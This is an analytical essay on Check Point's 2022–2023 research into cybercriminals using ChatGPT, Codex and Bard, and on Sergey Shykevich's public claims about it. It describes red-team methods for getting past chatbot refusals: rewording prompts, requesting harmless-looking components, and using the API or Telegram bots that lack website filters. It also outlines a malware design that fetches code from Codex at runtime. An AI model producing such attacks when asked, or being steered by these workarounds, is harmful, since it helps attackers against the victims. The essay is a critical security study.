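# Sergey Shykevich on cybercriminals' use of ChatGPT

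## Shykevich, Check Point and the December 2022 experiment

Sergey Shykevich heads threat intelligence at Check Point, an Israeli company that sells firewalls and other computer security products. In December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, he began warning in the press that the chatbot could write phishing emails and malware. Phishing emails pretend to come from someone the reader trusts, so that the reader will reveal data or open a harmful file. Malware is software that harms a computer, steals from it or takes control of it. From January 2023, he also spoke publicly about the company's reports that criminals had begun to use ChatGPT.

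Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who attacks computer systems, with what tools and for what purpose. Check Point's research arm, Check Point Research (CPR), does this work for the company. Check Point Research's *2025* (2026) describes the group's routine as following clues to the people behind an attack, identifying the threat, reporting it to those concerned and making sure that Check Point's customers are protected. Much of this never becomes public. What the group investigates changes with events. In late 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, Shykevich said in an interview, Check Point's *What you need to know about AI (and it might surprise you)*, that his team was mapping the state-backed hackers and political activists who were attacking the region's computers.

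In another interview from that period, Shykevich told Check Point that he had spent 15 years in threat intelligence. He had spent ten years in military intelligence, mostly in cyber-related posts, and about six in the private sector, the last two as manager of Check Point's Threat Intelligence Group (the figures are rounded and add up to 16). He had therefore been with the company for about a year when ChatGPT came out. According to the biography for his 2026 conference talk, *IP Cameras in Modern Warfare*, he led threat intelligence and cyber defence teams in government organisations, then led research at Q6 Cyber, a US company that gathers intelligence on cybercrime, and is now Check Point's Director of Threat Intelligence.

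Check Point makes its money by selling protection against the kind of attack Shykevich was warning about. His warnings shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the company's press statements warrant more scrutiny than its technical reports, which at least let readers follow what the researchers did.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*, a note from the same day, describes it as free to use during a "research preview". OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It also expected its content filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text. Before Check Point's experiment, then, it was already known that ChatGPT could produce harmful output, but not how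 far that output would go towards a working attack.

### An attack without writing code

CPR published its answer on 19 December. In *OpwnAI*, Sharon Ben-Moshe, Gil Gekker and Golan Cohen (2022) set out to build a complete "infection flow", the chain of steps from a first email to control of the victim's computer. They gave themselves one rule: "We did not write a single line of code". Two OpenAI systems, ChatGPT and Codex, would write everything, and the researchers would only fit the pieces together and run the result. Codex is a model that turns plain-language descriptions into program code and works best in Python.

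They chose an ordinary method of attack. The attacker uses an email to persuade someone to open a spreadsheet. A small program hidden in the spreadsheet then downloads a second program, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

According to SDxCentral's *Check Point* (2022), a news article on the experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT outright for a phishing email. ChatGPT wrote one in the name of a web-hosting company, along with a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy. The first draft told the customer to click on a link. An attacker would have needed to run a fake website behind that link, so the researchers asked for a new version that told the customer to open an attached Excel file instead, and they called the result excellent.

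Ben-Moshe and colleagues next asked ChatGPT for a macro to put inside the spreadsheet. Macros are short programs in Office documents, written in a language called VBA, which people use to automate their work and attackers have long used to start malware. ChatGPT wrote one that downloads a program from the internet and runs it. The researchers judged the first version "very naive" and, after some back and forth, got a better one that was still very basic. They stopped there because, as they put it, refining and disguising such code can go on for ever.

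Codex wrote the program for the macro to download, a reverse shell. It runs on the victim's computer, connects to the attacker's, and lets the attacker type commands for the victim's computer to run. The researchers then had Codex add some tools that an intruder might want. One looked for open network ports on a target machine, and another checked whether a website would pass an attacker's commands to its database. A third tried to detect whether the malware was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which defenders watch suspicious software. All of this was in Python, which the victim's computer might not have, so Codex completed the chain by writing the step that turns a Python script into an ordinary Windows program.

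Ben-Moshe and colleagues deliberately kept every piece simple to avoid publishing too much malicious code. The crude results are therefore a poor guide to the best the models could have done in 2022.

### The program that asked for its own code

The more original part of the report is a second program, which used Codex while it ran, through an API (an interface that lets other programs use a model). Once on the victim's machine, the program requested a reverse shell from Codex and ran the code it received. The attacker could then give the program instructions in English, and it would pass each one to Codex and immediately run the returned code.

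Ordinary malware carries its functions with it or downloads them from a server the attacker has stocked in advance. In this experiment, the functions were created only when someone asked for them. The researchers tried this because an intruder's needs change depending on what they find inside a network, and the design lets an attacker improvise without programming.

The program also has obvious weaknesses. Nobody reads the code before it runs, so any mistake the model makes is carried into the intrusion. The program also works only as long as OpenAI keeps answering its requests. In March 2023, David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in *ChatGPT and large language models* that the companies running such models will probably store an attacker's queries. OpenAI has also discontinued the model the program used, which its *Deprecations*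 page lists twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. An attacker would have had to change the program to use another model.

It is also unclear whether the no-code rule covered the second program. Ben-Moshe and colleagues write that all the code in this part of the work came from Codex, but they also say "we created" the second program. If they wrote the short piece of code that sends the requests and runs the replies, the most inventive part of the experiment was partly human work.

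The report closes with two examples of code to help defenders, also generated with Codex. One uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool for malware analysts, to search files for web addresses. The other uses a file's digital fingerprint to look up how many antivirus products flag it as malicious on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many such products. The researchers conceded that better free versions of both already existed, and offered the examples to give defenders ideas.

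### What Shykevich told the press

Shykevich spoke for the research but is not one of the three people named on it. His statement went out the same day with Check Point's press release, which Tech Economy's *ChatGPT Produces Malicious Emails and Code* (2022) reproduces. He said ChatGPT had the potential to "significantly alter the cyber threat landscape", because now "anyone with minimal resources and zero knowledge in code, can easily exploit it". He called the demonstration a warning to the public and described the two systems as another step in a "dangerous evolution" of attackers' capabilities.

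In the technical report, Ben-Moshe and colleagues wrote that the technology "lowers the required entrance bar for low skilled threat actors". This is a weaker claim than Shykevich's, because it implies that attackers still need some skill. Shykevich said that a malicious actor needed no coding experience, and he repeated this to Dark Reading in January 2023 for *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code*.

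The press picked up Shykevich's version. Tech Monitor printed his statement almost in full. TechRadar's headline, *ChatGPT is being used to create malicious emails and code*, is in the present tense, but the article describes only the researchers' own test. It also says a single simple command produced the infected spreadsheet, whereas Ben-Moshe and colleagues describe several rounds of revision. The SDxCentral piece was fairly faithful, but it was entered in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, under the title "ChatGPT Abused to Develop Malicious Softwares". The experiment involved no criminals, and CPR's evidence about them came only in January, from underground forums. Check Point Research also publicised the subject that month with a podcast episode, *AI Can Write Malware Now. Are We Doomed?* (2023).

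### How much the experiment supports

The researchers showed that, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people who know how attacks work could assemble a basic one from the model's output. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse did not prevent any stage of the attack, even when the request was explicitly for phishing.

The experiment did not test whether someone with "zero knowledge in code" could do the same, because everyone who took part had such knowledge. The rule kept the researchers from typing code, but they still used what they knew. They picked a route that criminals already favoured. They saw that a link needs a website behind it and an attachment does not, they recognised the first macro as naive, and they knew that a Python script is useless on a machine without Python. A beginner might have got stuck at any of these points or missed the problem.

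One reply is that the beginner could ask ChatGPT about those things as well. Jamie Moles, a senior technical manager at the security company ExtraHop, made roughly this argument to Tech Monitor after a small test. He got ChatGPT to explain how to use Metasploit, a standard tool for testing security, with EternalBlue, an attack method that the US National Security Agency developed and a hacker group leaked in 2017. He worried that the chatbot could teach people with little technical knowledge to do the same. But Moles is a professional too, and he knew which tool and which method to ask about. A novice who relies on ChatGPT also cannot tell when it is wrong, and in December 2022 it was often wrong. OpenAI warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers for that reason.

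Check Point's researchers show the outputs that worked but don't say how many prompts they tried, how many the model refused, or how many pieces of code failed to run. The missing counts matter a great deal for the claim about novices, though hardly at all for experts, who can discard a bad answer and ask again. They matter even more because, by OpenAI's account, a small change in the wording of a question could decide whether the model answered it correctly. The researchers also don't compare the results with what a beginner could already do using a search engine and free hacking tools. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot measure uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools already available.

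In March 2023, two public bodies gave different-sounding answers to the same question. In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C and Paul J argued that the models suited simple tasks and mainly saved time for experts, who can check the output. For complex malware, they said, an expert would do better to start from scratch than to correct the model's attempt. They rated the risk of a less skilled attacker writing "highly capable malware" as low. Europol, the EU's police agency, cited the December experiment in *ChatGPT* (2023) and took a view closer to Shykevich's, that even basic tools, such as phishing pages and malicious macros, enable someone without technical knowledge to attack a victim's system.

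The two positions are compatible, since one concerns highly capable malware and the other basic tools. Shykevich's sentence covers both, but the experiment is evidence only about basic tools. Europol's support for him is also weaker than it appears, because it rests on workshops with the agency's own specialists, who were again experts, and because Europol noted that all the information ChatGPT provides is already freely available on the internet. By late 2023 Shykevich himself was saying that AI-assisted malware was no better than what a good developer could write.

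Ben-Moshe and colleagues do not report testing the attack against an email filter, an antivirus product or an unsuspecting employee, and they state that defenders could stop it "using simple procedures". They do not name the procedures, but Microsoft was already introducing one. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Excel on Windows began to block macros in files from the internet in July 2022 for customers on the main update channel. Companies on the slowest channel got the change on 10 January 2023, three weeks after CPR's report. Recipients could still override the block, but only through the file's properties, and the change did not cover Macs. On an updated Windows machine, the block would normally have stopped the attack when the victim opened the spreadsheet.

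The researchers answered that this was "just an elementary showcase". They wrote that attackers could generate many slightly different versions of a script and use the API to automate more complicated attacks. Both forecasts are reasonable, but the experiment did not try either at any scale.

The phishing email is the strongest part of the experiment. Writing one takes no programming, so there is no code that could fail, and someone who knows nothing about computers can tell whether it reads well. David C and Paul J doubted that novices would write capable malware but expected more convincing phishing, particularly from attackers who have technical skills but lack language skills.

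## The January 2023 report on criminals using ChatGPT

ChatGPT had done best at phishing in the December experiment, but criminals' use of it for phishing is hard to prove, because an email doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Shykevich told the news site Insider that this was why his team turned to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. Farid (2023), in *It’s not just you*, quotes him as saying that the team wanted to learn whether its findings were "theoretical" or whether it could find "the bad guys using it in the wild". On underground forums, where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice, some people might say that they had used ChatGPT.

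The Insider article appeared on 25 February 2023, according to BakerHostetler (2023), a law firm whose partner Ed McAndrew was also quoted in the article. Farid's piece is an English repost, and Business24 carried a fuller version in Italian. Both versions date the start of the team's work to December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT existed. They then describe the December 2022 experiment, so the year is almost certainly a mistake. Because the mistake is in both versions, it probably comes from Insider.

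Check Point Research published *Cybercriminals Starting to Use ChatGPT* on 6 January 2023. The researchers had looked through several major forums, and they presented three cases from the last eleven days of December. They don't say how many threads they read or how they chose these cases, so the report can show that such posts existed but not how common they were. None of the cases involves a phishing email, the use that had prompted the team to search the forums.

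### The infostealer

On 29 December, a member of a popular forum started a thread called "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware". He wrote that he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware described in research publications and in articles about common strains. His main example was an infostealer, a program that collects files or passwords and sends them to the attacker. It was a Python script that searched a computer for 12 common file types, including Office documents, PDFs and images. It copied the files to a temporary folder, zipped them and uploaded them to a server whose address was fixed in the code.

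CPR analysed the script and confirmed that it was a basic infostealer of this kind. It noted that the author had not encrypted the stolen files, so outsiders might obtain them too. He had also posted a short Java program that downloaded PuTTY, a common and harmless tool for logging in to other computers, and secretly ran it. With a different download address, the same program could install malware.

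This man was experienced. He had earlier shared scripts that automate what an intruder does after breaking in, a C++ program for tricking users into revealing their passwords, and pirated copies of SpyNote, which gives an attacker remote control of an Android phone. CPR concluded that he was writing to show less capable criminals how to use ChatGPT, with examples they could use immediately.

CPR describes only one program in the report as doing what its author claimed, and that author was able to correct ChatGPT's mistakes. How much he corrected is unknown. CPR checked what the code did, but the researchers had only his posts as evidence of ChatGPT's part in writing it.

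### The encryption script and its author

A forum member called USDoD had posted a different kind of Python script on 21 December, stressing that it was the first script he had created. Another member said the code looked like OpenAI's, and USDoD replied that OpenAI had given him a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script with a nice scope". The word "finish" doesn't make clear how much he had written before he asked for help.

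CPR called the script a "hodgepodge" of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files. One part generated a signing key. Another used the ciphers Blowfish and Twofish, with a password written into the code, to encrypt either a list of files or everything in a chosen folder. Other functions compared files by their digital fingerprints. Every encryption function had a matching decryption function. All of this has legitimate uses, and the script was harmless as posted, but CPR warned that someone could easily change it to encrypt a whole computer without the user doing anything. If "the script and syntax problems are fixed", it could then become ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

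The script may not have worked at all, because Python does not run a file that contains a syntax error. SC Media's *Cybercriminals are already using ChatGPT to own you* nevertheless reported that Check Point had found it "functional". Correcting the syntax would not have been enough to make it good ransomware. A victim who obtained the script would have had the password and the functions for decrypting the files, and CPR describes nothing in it that would deliver it to a victim or demand money.

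The researchers judged that USDoD was not a developer and had limited technical skills. Shykevich went further, telling Insider that the people who wrote the script (he used the plural) "had never developed anything before". USDoD was already well known for other activities. CPR noted that he sold stolen databases and access to companies' systems, and that he had recently shared what was allegedly the member database of InfraGard, an FBI programme for exchanging security information with private companies.

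KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, had reported that theft on 13 December, eight days before the script appeared. USDoD told Krebs that he had applied for membership in the name of the head of a large US financial company, and that the FBI had approved the application. He also said, in Krebs's paraphrase, that he "asked a friend to code a script in Python" to download the details of more than 80,000 members. This remark is the best evidence that his claim of inexperience was true, because he made it before anyone had asked him about ChatGPT and it didn't flatter him.

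In September 2023, he gave a long interview to the website DataBreaches.net, published as *I'm Not Pro-Russia and I'm Not a Terrorist!* (Dissent, 2023). He said he had been hacking since 1999, when he was 11, and that a software developer had helped him build his skills. He also said he had broken into the US Army and defence contractors under the name NetSec. Asked how much he relied on social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access, he answered "100%".

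USDoD's account of himself isn't wholly reliable. In October 2024, Brazilian police reportedly arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of being USDoD, and he would have been about eight in 1999. According to police quoted by The Record, the arrested man was responsible for large leaks, including one from Airbus that USDoD had claimed. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that in August 2024 USDoD posted code for attacking WordPress websites and said he had written it himself. Even if he had, he could have learned how in the 20 months since his "first script".

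USDoD may well have been new to programming in December 2022, but he had already carried out a major theft without being able to code, because he could deceive the FBI and had a friend who could write Python. ChatGPT offered him a substitute for the friend. That is some help, but far less than an ordinary person would need to become a cybercriminal.

### Marketplace code and side businesses

The remaining case is a New Year's Eve forum thread about "abusing ChatGPT" to build dark web marketplaces, where people trade stolen accounts, payment cards, malware or drugs. A forum member posted code there that fetched the current prices of Bitcoin, Monero and Ethereum from an outside service. A marketplace that takes cryptocurrency needs those prices to work out what to charge.

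SC Media adds that the code was in PHP, a language for building websites, and that the author was addressing "skids", or "script kiddies", people who use hacking tools without understanding them. He wanted to spare them from learning a programming language or how to build a basic web page. CPR doesn't say how skilled he was himself and doesn't report testing the code.

A price lookup doesn't support CPR's claim that he "shows how easy it is to create a Dark Web marketplace". Any legitimate shop that accepts Bitcoin needs the same function, and it is among the easiest parts of such a site to write. Someone opening a criminal marketplace must also handle payments, keep the site hidden and persuade criminals to trust it with their money. SC Media made the code sound even more advanced by describing it as an add-on that processed payments.

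At the start of 2023, CPR found more discussions on other forums about making money with OpenAI's products. Most proposed generating pictures with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model, and selling them on sites such as Etsy. One forum member explained how to generate an e-book or short chapter with ChatGPT and sell it. CPR called these schemes fraudulent but didn't say whom they would defraud. Selling a generated picture or book isn't fraud in itself, though it could be if the seller lied about how it was made.

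### How Shykevich read the cases

Shykevich told SC Media that most of the examples were of the kind his team had expected, but "it happened much faster than I thought it would happen", within two or three weeks. That matches the date of USDoD's script, which he posted exactly three weeks after ChatGPT's release. *I, Chatbot* (2023), a report by the security company Recorded Future dated 26 January, describes even earlier activity, with many forum users sharing "buggy but functional malware" within days of the launch.

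Criminals' fast adoption of ChatGPT is weak evidence of harm, though, because the website was free, famous and took only a few minutes to try. CPR does not report that anyone used the code against a victim in any of the three cases.

Shykevich also told SC Media that if people could produce malware "without knowing a single line of code", then "the entry level to become a cybercriminal becomes extremely low". He added that everyone could do this now. The cases give this claim little support. The infostealer's author could program, CPR doesn't discuss the marketplace author's ability, and USDoD's script still needed repair.

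He was more careful elsewhere. In Check Point's press release, reproduced in Global Security Mag's *Check Point Research* (2023), he said ChatGPT could speed up hackers' work by giving them "a good starting point" and called the tools "pretty basic". He told Insider that much of the encryption script was correct but it contained errors. In Business24's version of the article, he also said ChatGPT could not yet help make sophisticated malware or a convincing copy of a large bank's website. The three cases fit these statements much better than his statement about the entry level.

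### Hutchins's objections

Marcus Hutchins, the British security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, published the fullest reply in February 2023. In *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, a post on his blog MalwareTech, he argued that the chatbot was close to useless to the unskilled criminals it supposedly empowered.

Hutchins had asked ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, from the Chrome browser. The program looked plausible but could not have worked. It had a placeholder where the user's name belonged and looked in a folder that was wrong for his computer. It read the cookie file in the wrong format and did not decrypt the contents. It also printed the cookies on the victim's screen instead of sending them anywhere. Hutchins recognized these errors because he had written malware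 and knew how Chrome stores its data, whereas a novice would know only that the program had failed.

USDoD's script fits this objection well, because he posted it with its errors still in it. The infostealer fits less well, because it found, copied, compressed and uploaded files, whereas Hutchins wrote that ChatGPT lost track as soon as someone tried to combine several components. The infostealer's author may have joined the parts himself. If he didn't, Hutchins underrated ChatGPT's ability to do a simple task in Python. Hutchins did concede that ChatGPT could probably write a program to encrypt files, which is roughly what USDoD had asked it to do.

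A novice could also avoid the problem by copying a more skilled criminal's working code, which the infostealer's author was offering. But the novice would then need only the forum, and ChatGPT would be useful to the skilled criminal instead.

Hutchins also argued that ChatGPT could write such code because it had learned from public code, and that anyone who wanted malware could find thousands of examples through Google or pay a developer on a forum. In most of his tests, he found an equivalent example by searching faster than he could get past ChatGPT's filters.

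This is Hutchins's most damaging point against the three cases. The infostealer's author was recreating malware from published descriptions, and he was already giving away SpyNote, a far more powerful tool. USDoD had a friend to help him. Websites routinely fetch cryptocurrency prices. CPR doesn't compare any of the code with what the same people could have found or bought, so the report, like the December experiment, can't show uplift. But Hutchins timed himself, and he is an expert who knew what to search for. Someone who can't name the technique he needs might do better by describing the task to a chatbot, even if he then struggles to correct the answer.

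Hutchins's third argument was that the forum posts were "circular reporting". Security companies, he said, had spent months advertising ChatGPT as a hacking tool and were now pointing to criminals who had heard the advertising. He compared this to announcing that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans, then citing the online discussion that followed as proof that the money existed. The posts he had seen came from people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers seeking attention, or people who couldn't code and wanted to know why their snippets didn't work.

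The dates are consistent with this explanation. All three cases come after 19 December, when Check Point publicised its experiment, and USDoD posted only two days later. But by CPR's account he mentioned OpenAI's help only after another member had recognised the style, which doesn't fit someone joining a craze. Recorded Future's observations also begin within days of ChatGPT's launch, before Check Point had published anything on the subject, although other experts' warnings were already circulating. The comparison with the beans also fails where there is code to examine, because publicity may explain why the infostealer's author tried ChatGPT and boasted about it, but his program still collected files.

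Hutchins also observed that most of the examples were in Python or PHP, which malware authors rarely use because Windows doesn't run them without extra software. This objection applies to the infostealer and the encryption script but not to the marketplace code, since PHP is a common choice for websites.

He was equally dismissive of the idea that ChatGPT would help with phishing. He wrote that criminals could already copy a real company's email and change the text, and that they had long used Google Translate or hired translators. CPR's cases include no emails, so they can't settle that dispute.

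### Forum posts and Check Point's interest

People on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate, since a reputation there helps them sell things, and reason to keep quiet about methods that work. A search of the forums can therefore pick up boastful users and miss serious ones. Later research by other security companies found plenty of discussion but little achievement. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* describes many forum members as sceptical of the technology. In TechRadar's *AI and ChatGPT are scary, according to cybercriminals*, Christopher Budd, a research director at Sophos, called the results of their attempts "rudimentary". Claims in advertisements call for the same caution. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* mentions the developer of GoMailPro, a program that spammers use, who announced in his own sales thread in April 2023 that it now included ChatGPT. Trend Micro wrote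 only that he had "allegedly" added it.

In Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier took Check Point's findings seriously but didn't know "how much of a thing this will end up being". He thought the code was poor but likely to improve. In a comment on the post, a reader named Stéphane Bortzmeyer called the report "a PR attempt to benefit from the current interest in ChatGPT".

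Check Point's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt the posts, which CPR dated and reproduced in screenshots, or the existence of USDoD, whom Krebs had interviewed independently. It does justify closer scrutiny of the general claims CPR based on the posts. CPR wrote that some of the cases "clearly showed" that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools had "no development skills at all", but the report offers evidence of this for only one of the three people whose posts it describes, USDoD. The press release also suggested that such people could each become a "fully-fledged cybercriminal with technical capabilities".

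The technical report was more restrained on other points. CPR described the tools as "pretty basic", disclosed the errors in USDoD's script, and wrote that it was "still too early to decide" whether ChatGPT would become criminals' favourite tool. The press release kept the first two caveats but omitted the third. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) kept some of the restraint, referring to "low-level cyber tools". Dark Reading wrote that the chatbot was allowing people with "absolutely no coding experience" to develop malware.

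## Russian access, the OpenAI API and Google Bard

In January 2023, Shykevich told SC Media that his team had not yet seen many Russian-speaking criminals experimenting with ChatGPT. He said it worked best in English, but he expected them to start using it eventually because many Russian hackers had long struggled to write convincing phishing emails in English. A week after its report on the three forum cases, CPR published signs that Russian-speaking criminals were interested in ChatGPT.

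### Getting in from Russia

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia. Check Point Research's *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI's Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT* describes discussions on Russian underground forums about how to get access anyway, which meant getting past OpenAI's checks on a user's IP address, phone number and payment card. Check Point Research published three screenshots. One showed a forum member asking how best to pay for an upgraded OpenAI account with a stolen card, and another showed a discussion of how to bypass the country block. The third showed tutorials on registering for ChatGPT through semi-legal Russian text-message services.

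Only the stolen card points to a crime. The country block also kept out Russian students and programmers, so people who wanted to get around it may not have planned anything illegal. The man with the card was only asking a question, and CPR doesn't report whether he got an account. CPR did say it had examples of "it" already in use, but "it" refers to the text-message services, so the examples show at most that people were registering. The researchers believed that the hackers were "most likely" trying out ChatGPT in their daily criminal work, but presented no phishing email or malware that any of these people had made with it.

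The report's title is also misleading, because the restrictions it describes limited where people could use ChatGPT, not what they could do with it. A Russian criminal who got past them would have met the same refusals as everyone else. He wouldn't have needed a card for ChatGPT, which was still free, but according to CPR, the forum member with the stolen card wanted to use the API.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Try to Bypass ChatGPT's Restrictions For Malicious Purposes* attributes the report's main judgements to Shykevich. He said it was "not extremely difficult" to get round the country restrictions, and that criminals were growing more interested because the technology "can make a hacker more cost-efficient".

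He seems to have been right about the restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of accounts, very likely run from Russia, whose operators had used VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. OpenAI still did not allow access from Russia, so these operators had got past the same barrier, though they were spreading propaganda rather than writing malware.

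CPR gave no figures for the cost savings. Its claim is still easier to believe than Shykevich's December statement about people with "zero knowledge in code", because an experienced criminal can correct the tool's mistakes.

### The API

On 7 February 2023, Check Point Research (CPR) reported that the ChatGPT website would no longer write malware or a phishing email impersonating a bank, although it had met such requests in the December experiment. But criminals on the forums were telling each other that they could get this material through OpenAI's API, which CPR said had "very few if any anti-abuse measures".

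CPR gave two examples. One criminal was advertising a bot on the messaging app Telegram that passed customers' requests to the API and returned the answers. Customers got 20 free queries and then paid $5.50 for every 100. Another criminal had shared a basic script that queried the API directly. CPR also showed a phishing email and some malware code from a Telegram bot.

The API could allow requests that the website refused because some safeguards may apply only to the website. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and the model then tends to refuse them wherever people use it. The developer can also put checks around the model, such as a filter on what users type on the website, but these don't apply to requests sent through the API unless the developer installs them there too. A business that builds a product on the API may add its own checks, but a reseller who advertises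 a bot without restrictions won't.

The model may also have been different. CPR mentions GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as the one people were connecting to Telegram, though it also says that the bot's customers were using ChatGPT. If the bot ran on GPT-3, its customers were using a model with weaker safeguards rather than defeating ChatGPT's. This matters little to a criminal, but it affects the remedy, because in that case OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse every harmful request without affecting the bot.

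A reseller also made the restrictions on Russian access less important. His customers needed only Telegram, so only he had to pass OpenAI's checks on location, phone number and payment card. CPR included a screenshot showing Russian criminals' interest in connecting their Telegram channels to OpenAI's models in this way.

Shykevich's statement, which NCN Online published, repeats much of the technical report almost word for word. He said that the API had "very few anti-abuse measures in place" and that criminals were making "continuous efforts" to find ways round ChatGPT's restrictions. Unlike in December, he kept to the research findings and made no claim about people without skills.

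This is the best supported of CPR's three findings, because it describes how OpenAI's product behaved, which anyone with an API account could have checked. It was not entirely new, since the December experiment had already included a program that obtained malicious code from Codex through the API. But now criminals had noticed the gap, and one of them was trying to make money from it. It is unknown whether he succeeded. CPR gives his asking price but doesn't say how many people paid it, how many requests anyone tried, whether the API refused any of them, or whether the malware code worked.

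The same report mentions a criminal who used ChatGPT to "improve" a basic infostealer from 2019. CPR says the original code was not difficult to write, but doesn't say what the improvement was. The malware was three years older than ChatGPT, so the chatbot contributed only the changes, and readers can't judge how much it helped without knowing what they were.

### Bard against ChatGPT

Google opened Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. In April, Prakash (2023) reported in *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* that a nonprofit group had got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics. In July, Check Point Research (CPR) published *Lowering the Bar(d)*, which tested whether criminals could use Bard for phishing and malware and compared it with ChatGPT. The researchers usually began with a plain request and reworded it if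 the chatbot refused.

| Request | ChatGPT | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email, plain request | Refused | Refused |
| Phishing email, reworded | Refused | Wrote it |
| Malware, plain request | Refused | Refused |
| Malware, with a justification | Refused | Refused |
| Keylogger, general request | Refused | Wrote it |
| Keylogger, reworded | Wrote it, with a warning | Wrote it |
| Ransomware, plain request | Not shown | Refused |
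| Ransomware, reworded | Not shown | Refused, then wrote it |

Bard wrote a phishing email that impersonated a particular financial service, and the researchers called it well written. They then used Bard to revise and extend its ransomware code until they had what they called a working script, but they don't say how they tested it.

CPR concluded that Bard's restrictions on cybercrime were "significantly lower" than ChatGPT's and resembled those ChatGPT had at launch. It also wrote that Bard imposed "almost no restrictions" on phishing emails.

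The results point in that direction, but CPR shows only six requests that it put to both chatbots, and the answers differed on two. The statement about phishing is based on two requests to Bard, which refused one. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same request, and CPR doesn't report repeating any. A single repetition with a different result could have halved the gap or widened it. By July 2023, ChatGPT ran on either GPT-3.5 or the newer GPT-4, and CPR doesn't say which one it compared with Bard.

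CPR shows no ChatGPT results for ransomware, the most alarming item on the list. The news site Mashable noticed the gap and ran the test itself. Its article, which 101feeds reposted on 14 July as *Google's Bard AI chatbot is vulnerable to use by hackers* (2023), reports two requests to ChatGPT. The first was a slightly softened version of an obvious request that Bard had refused. ChatGPT also refused, saying that the request described ransomware. The second was the less obvious request that had worked on Bard, and ChatGPT answered it with "what appears to be useable code".

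The two chatbots therefore behaved alike on ransomware. Mashable's test was as small as CPR's, and the journalist doesn't report running the code, but one success shows that ChatGPT could fail in the same way. The ransomware result is evidence that Bard's safeguards were weak, but not that they were weaker than ChatGPT's. The only evidence for a difference is one phishing email and one keylogger.

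Mashable's writer still thought Bard was easier to trick, but doubted that either chatbot was "likely to mint any new hackers". The successful request named a particular encryption method, and the writer reasoned that anyone who could word it probably had some coding knowledge already. CPR's researchers had such knowledge, both here and in the December experiment.

In his comment on the findings in Global Security Mag's *Check Point Research's security analysis spurs concerns over Google Bard's limitations* (2023), Shykevich said that Google had not learned from ChatGPT's early mistakes and that Bard was "still at a very immature stage". He hoped that Bard would adopt the necessary limits as it developed. He credited OpenAI with changes over the previous six months that had made criminals' lives "much more difficult".

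CPR's table of refusals partly supports that praise, since ChatGPT had written a phishing email on request in December and now refused to write two. Mashable's result counts against the praise. CPR also doesn't report retesting the API, where it had found the largest gap in February. Neither CPR's report nor Mashable's article includes a response from Google.

### Shykevich's remedies and OpenAI's practice

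Shykevich had suggested two remedies to SC Media in January. OpenAI could block users after a certain number of attempts to get round its controls. It could also attach a digital signature to ChatGPT's output, so that the company or the police could trace a piece of malware to the person or computer that had requested it. He didn't think refusals alone would be enough. By his account, OpenAI had added new controls within an hour of Check Point publishing its findings, and he expected the cycle of workarounds and new controls to continue.

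Both proposals involve identifying people, and OpenAI has since put much of its effort into this. It has published reports on misuse since February 2024. By October 2025, it had acted against more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It bans the networks' accounts and shares what it learns with other companies and sometimes the authorities.

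In one case from that report, which OpenAI also published separately as *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI banned accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Their users were developing tools with ChatGPT for stealing passwords, controlling other people's computers and avoiding detection. Shykevich had expected Russian-speaking criminals to use ChatGPT, but for help with their English rather than with programming. Many of the requests required a deep knowledge of Windows, so these users were not beginners.

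ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious code, including keyloggers. They got round this by asking for components that had legitimate uses, then probably assembled them elsewhere. CPR and Mashable had found the same weakness in 2023, when a chatbot would refuse to write something requested by name but would write it from a description.

Shykevich's first remedy, a limit on forbidden requests, would catch people who keep making them, but these users could get much of what they wanted without making any. OpenAI doesn't describe a fixed number of attempts after which it blocks someone. It says it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", which is better suited to catching users like these, whose requests look suspicious only when read together. This approach also leaves more to the company's judgement, and outsiders can't check how many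 criminals it misses or how many innocent users it bans.

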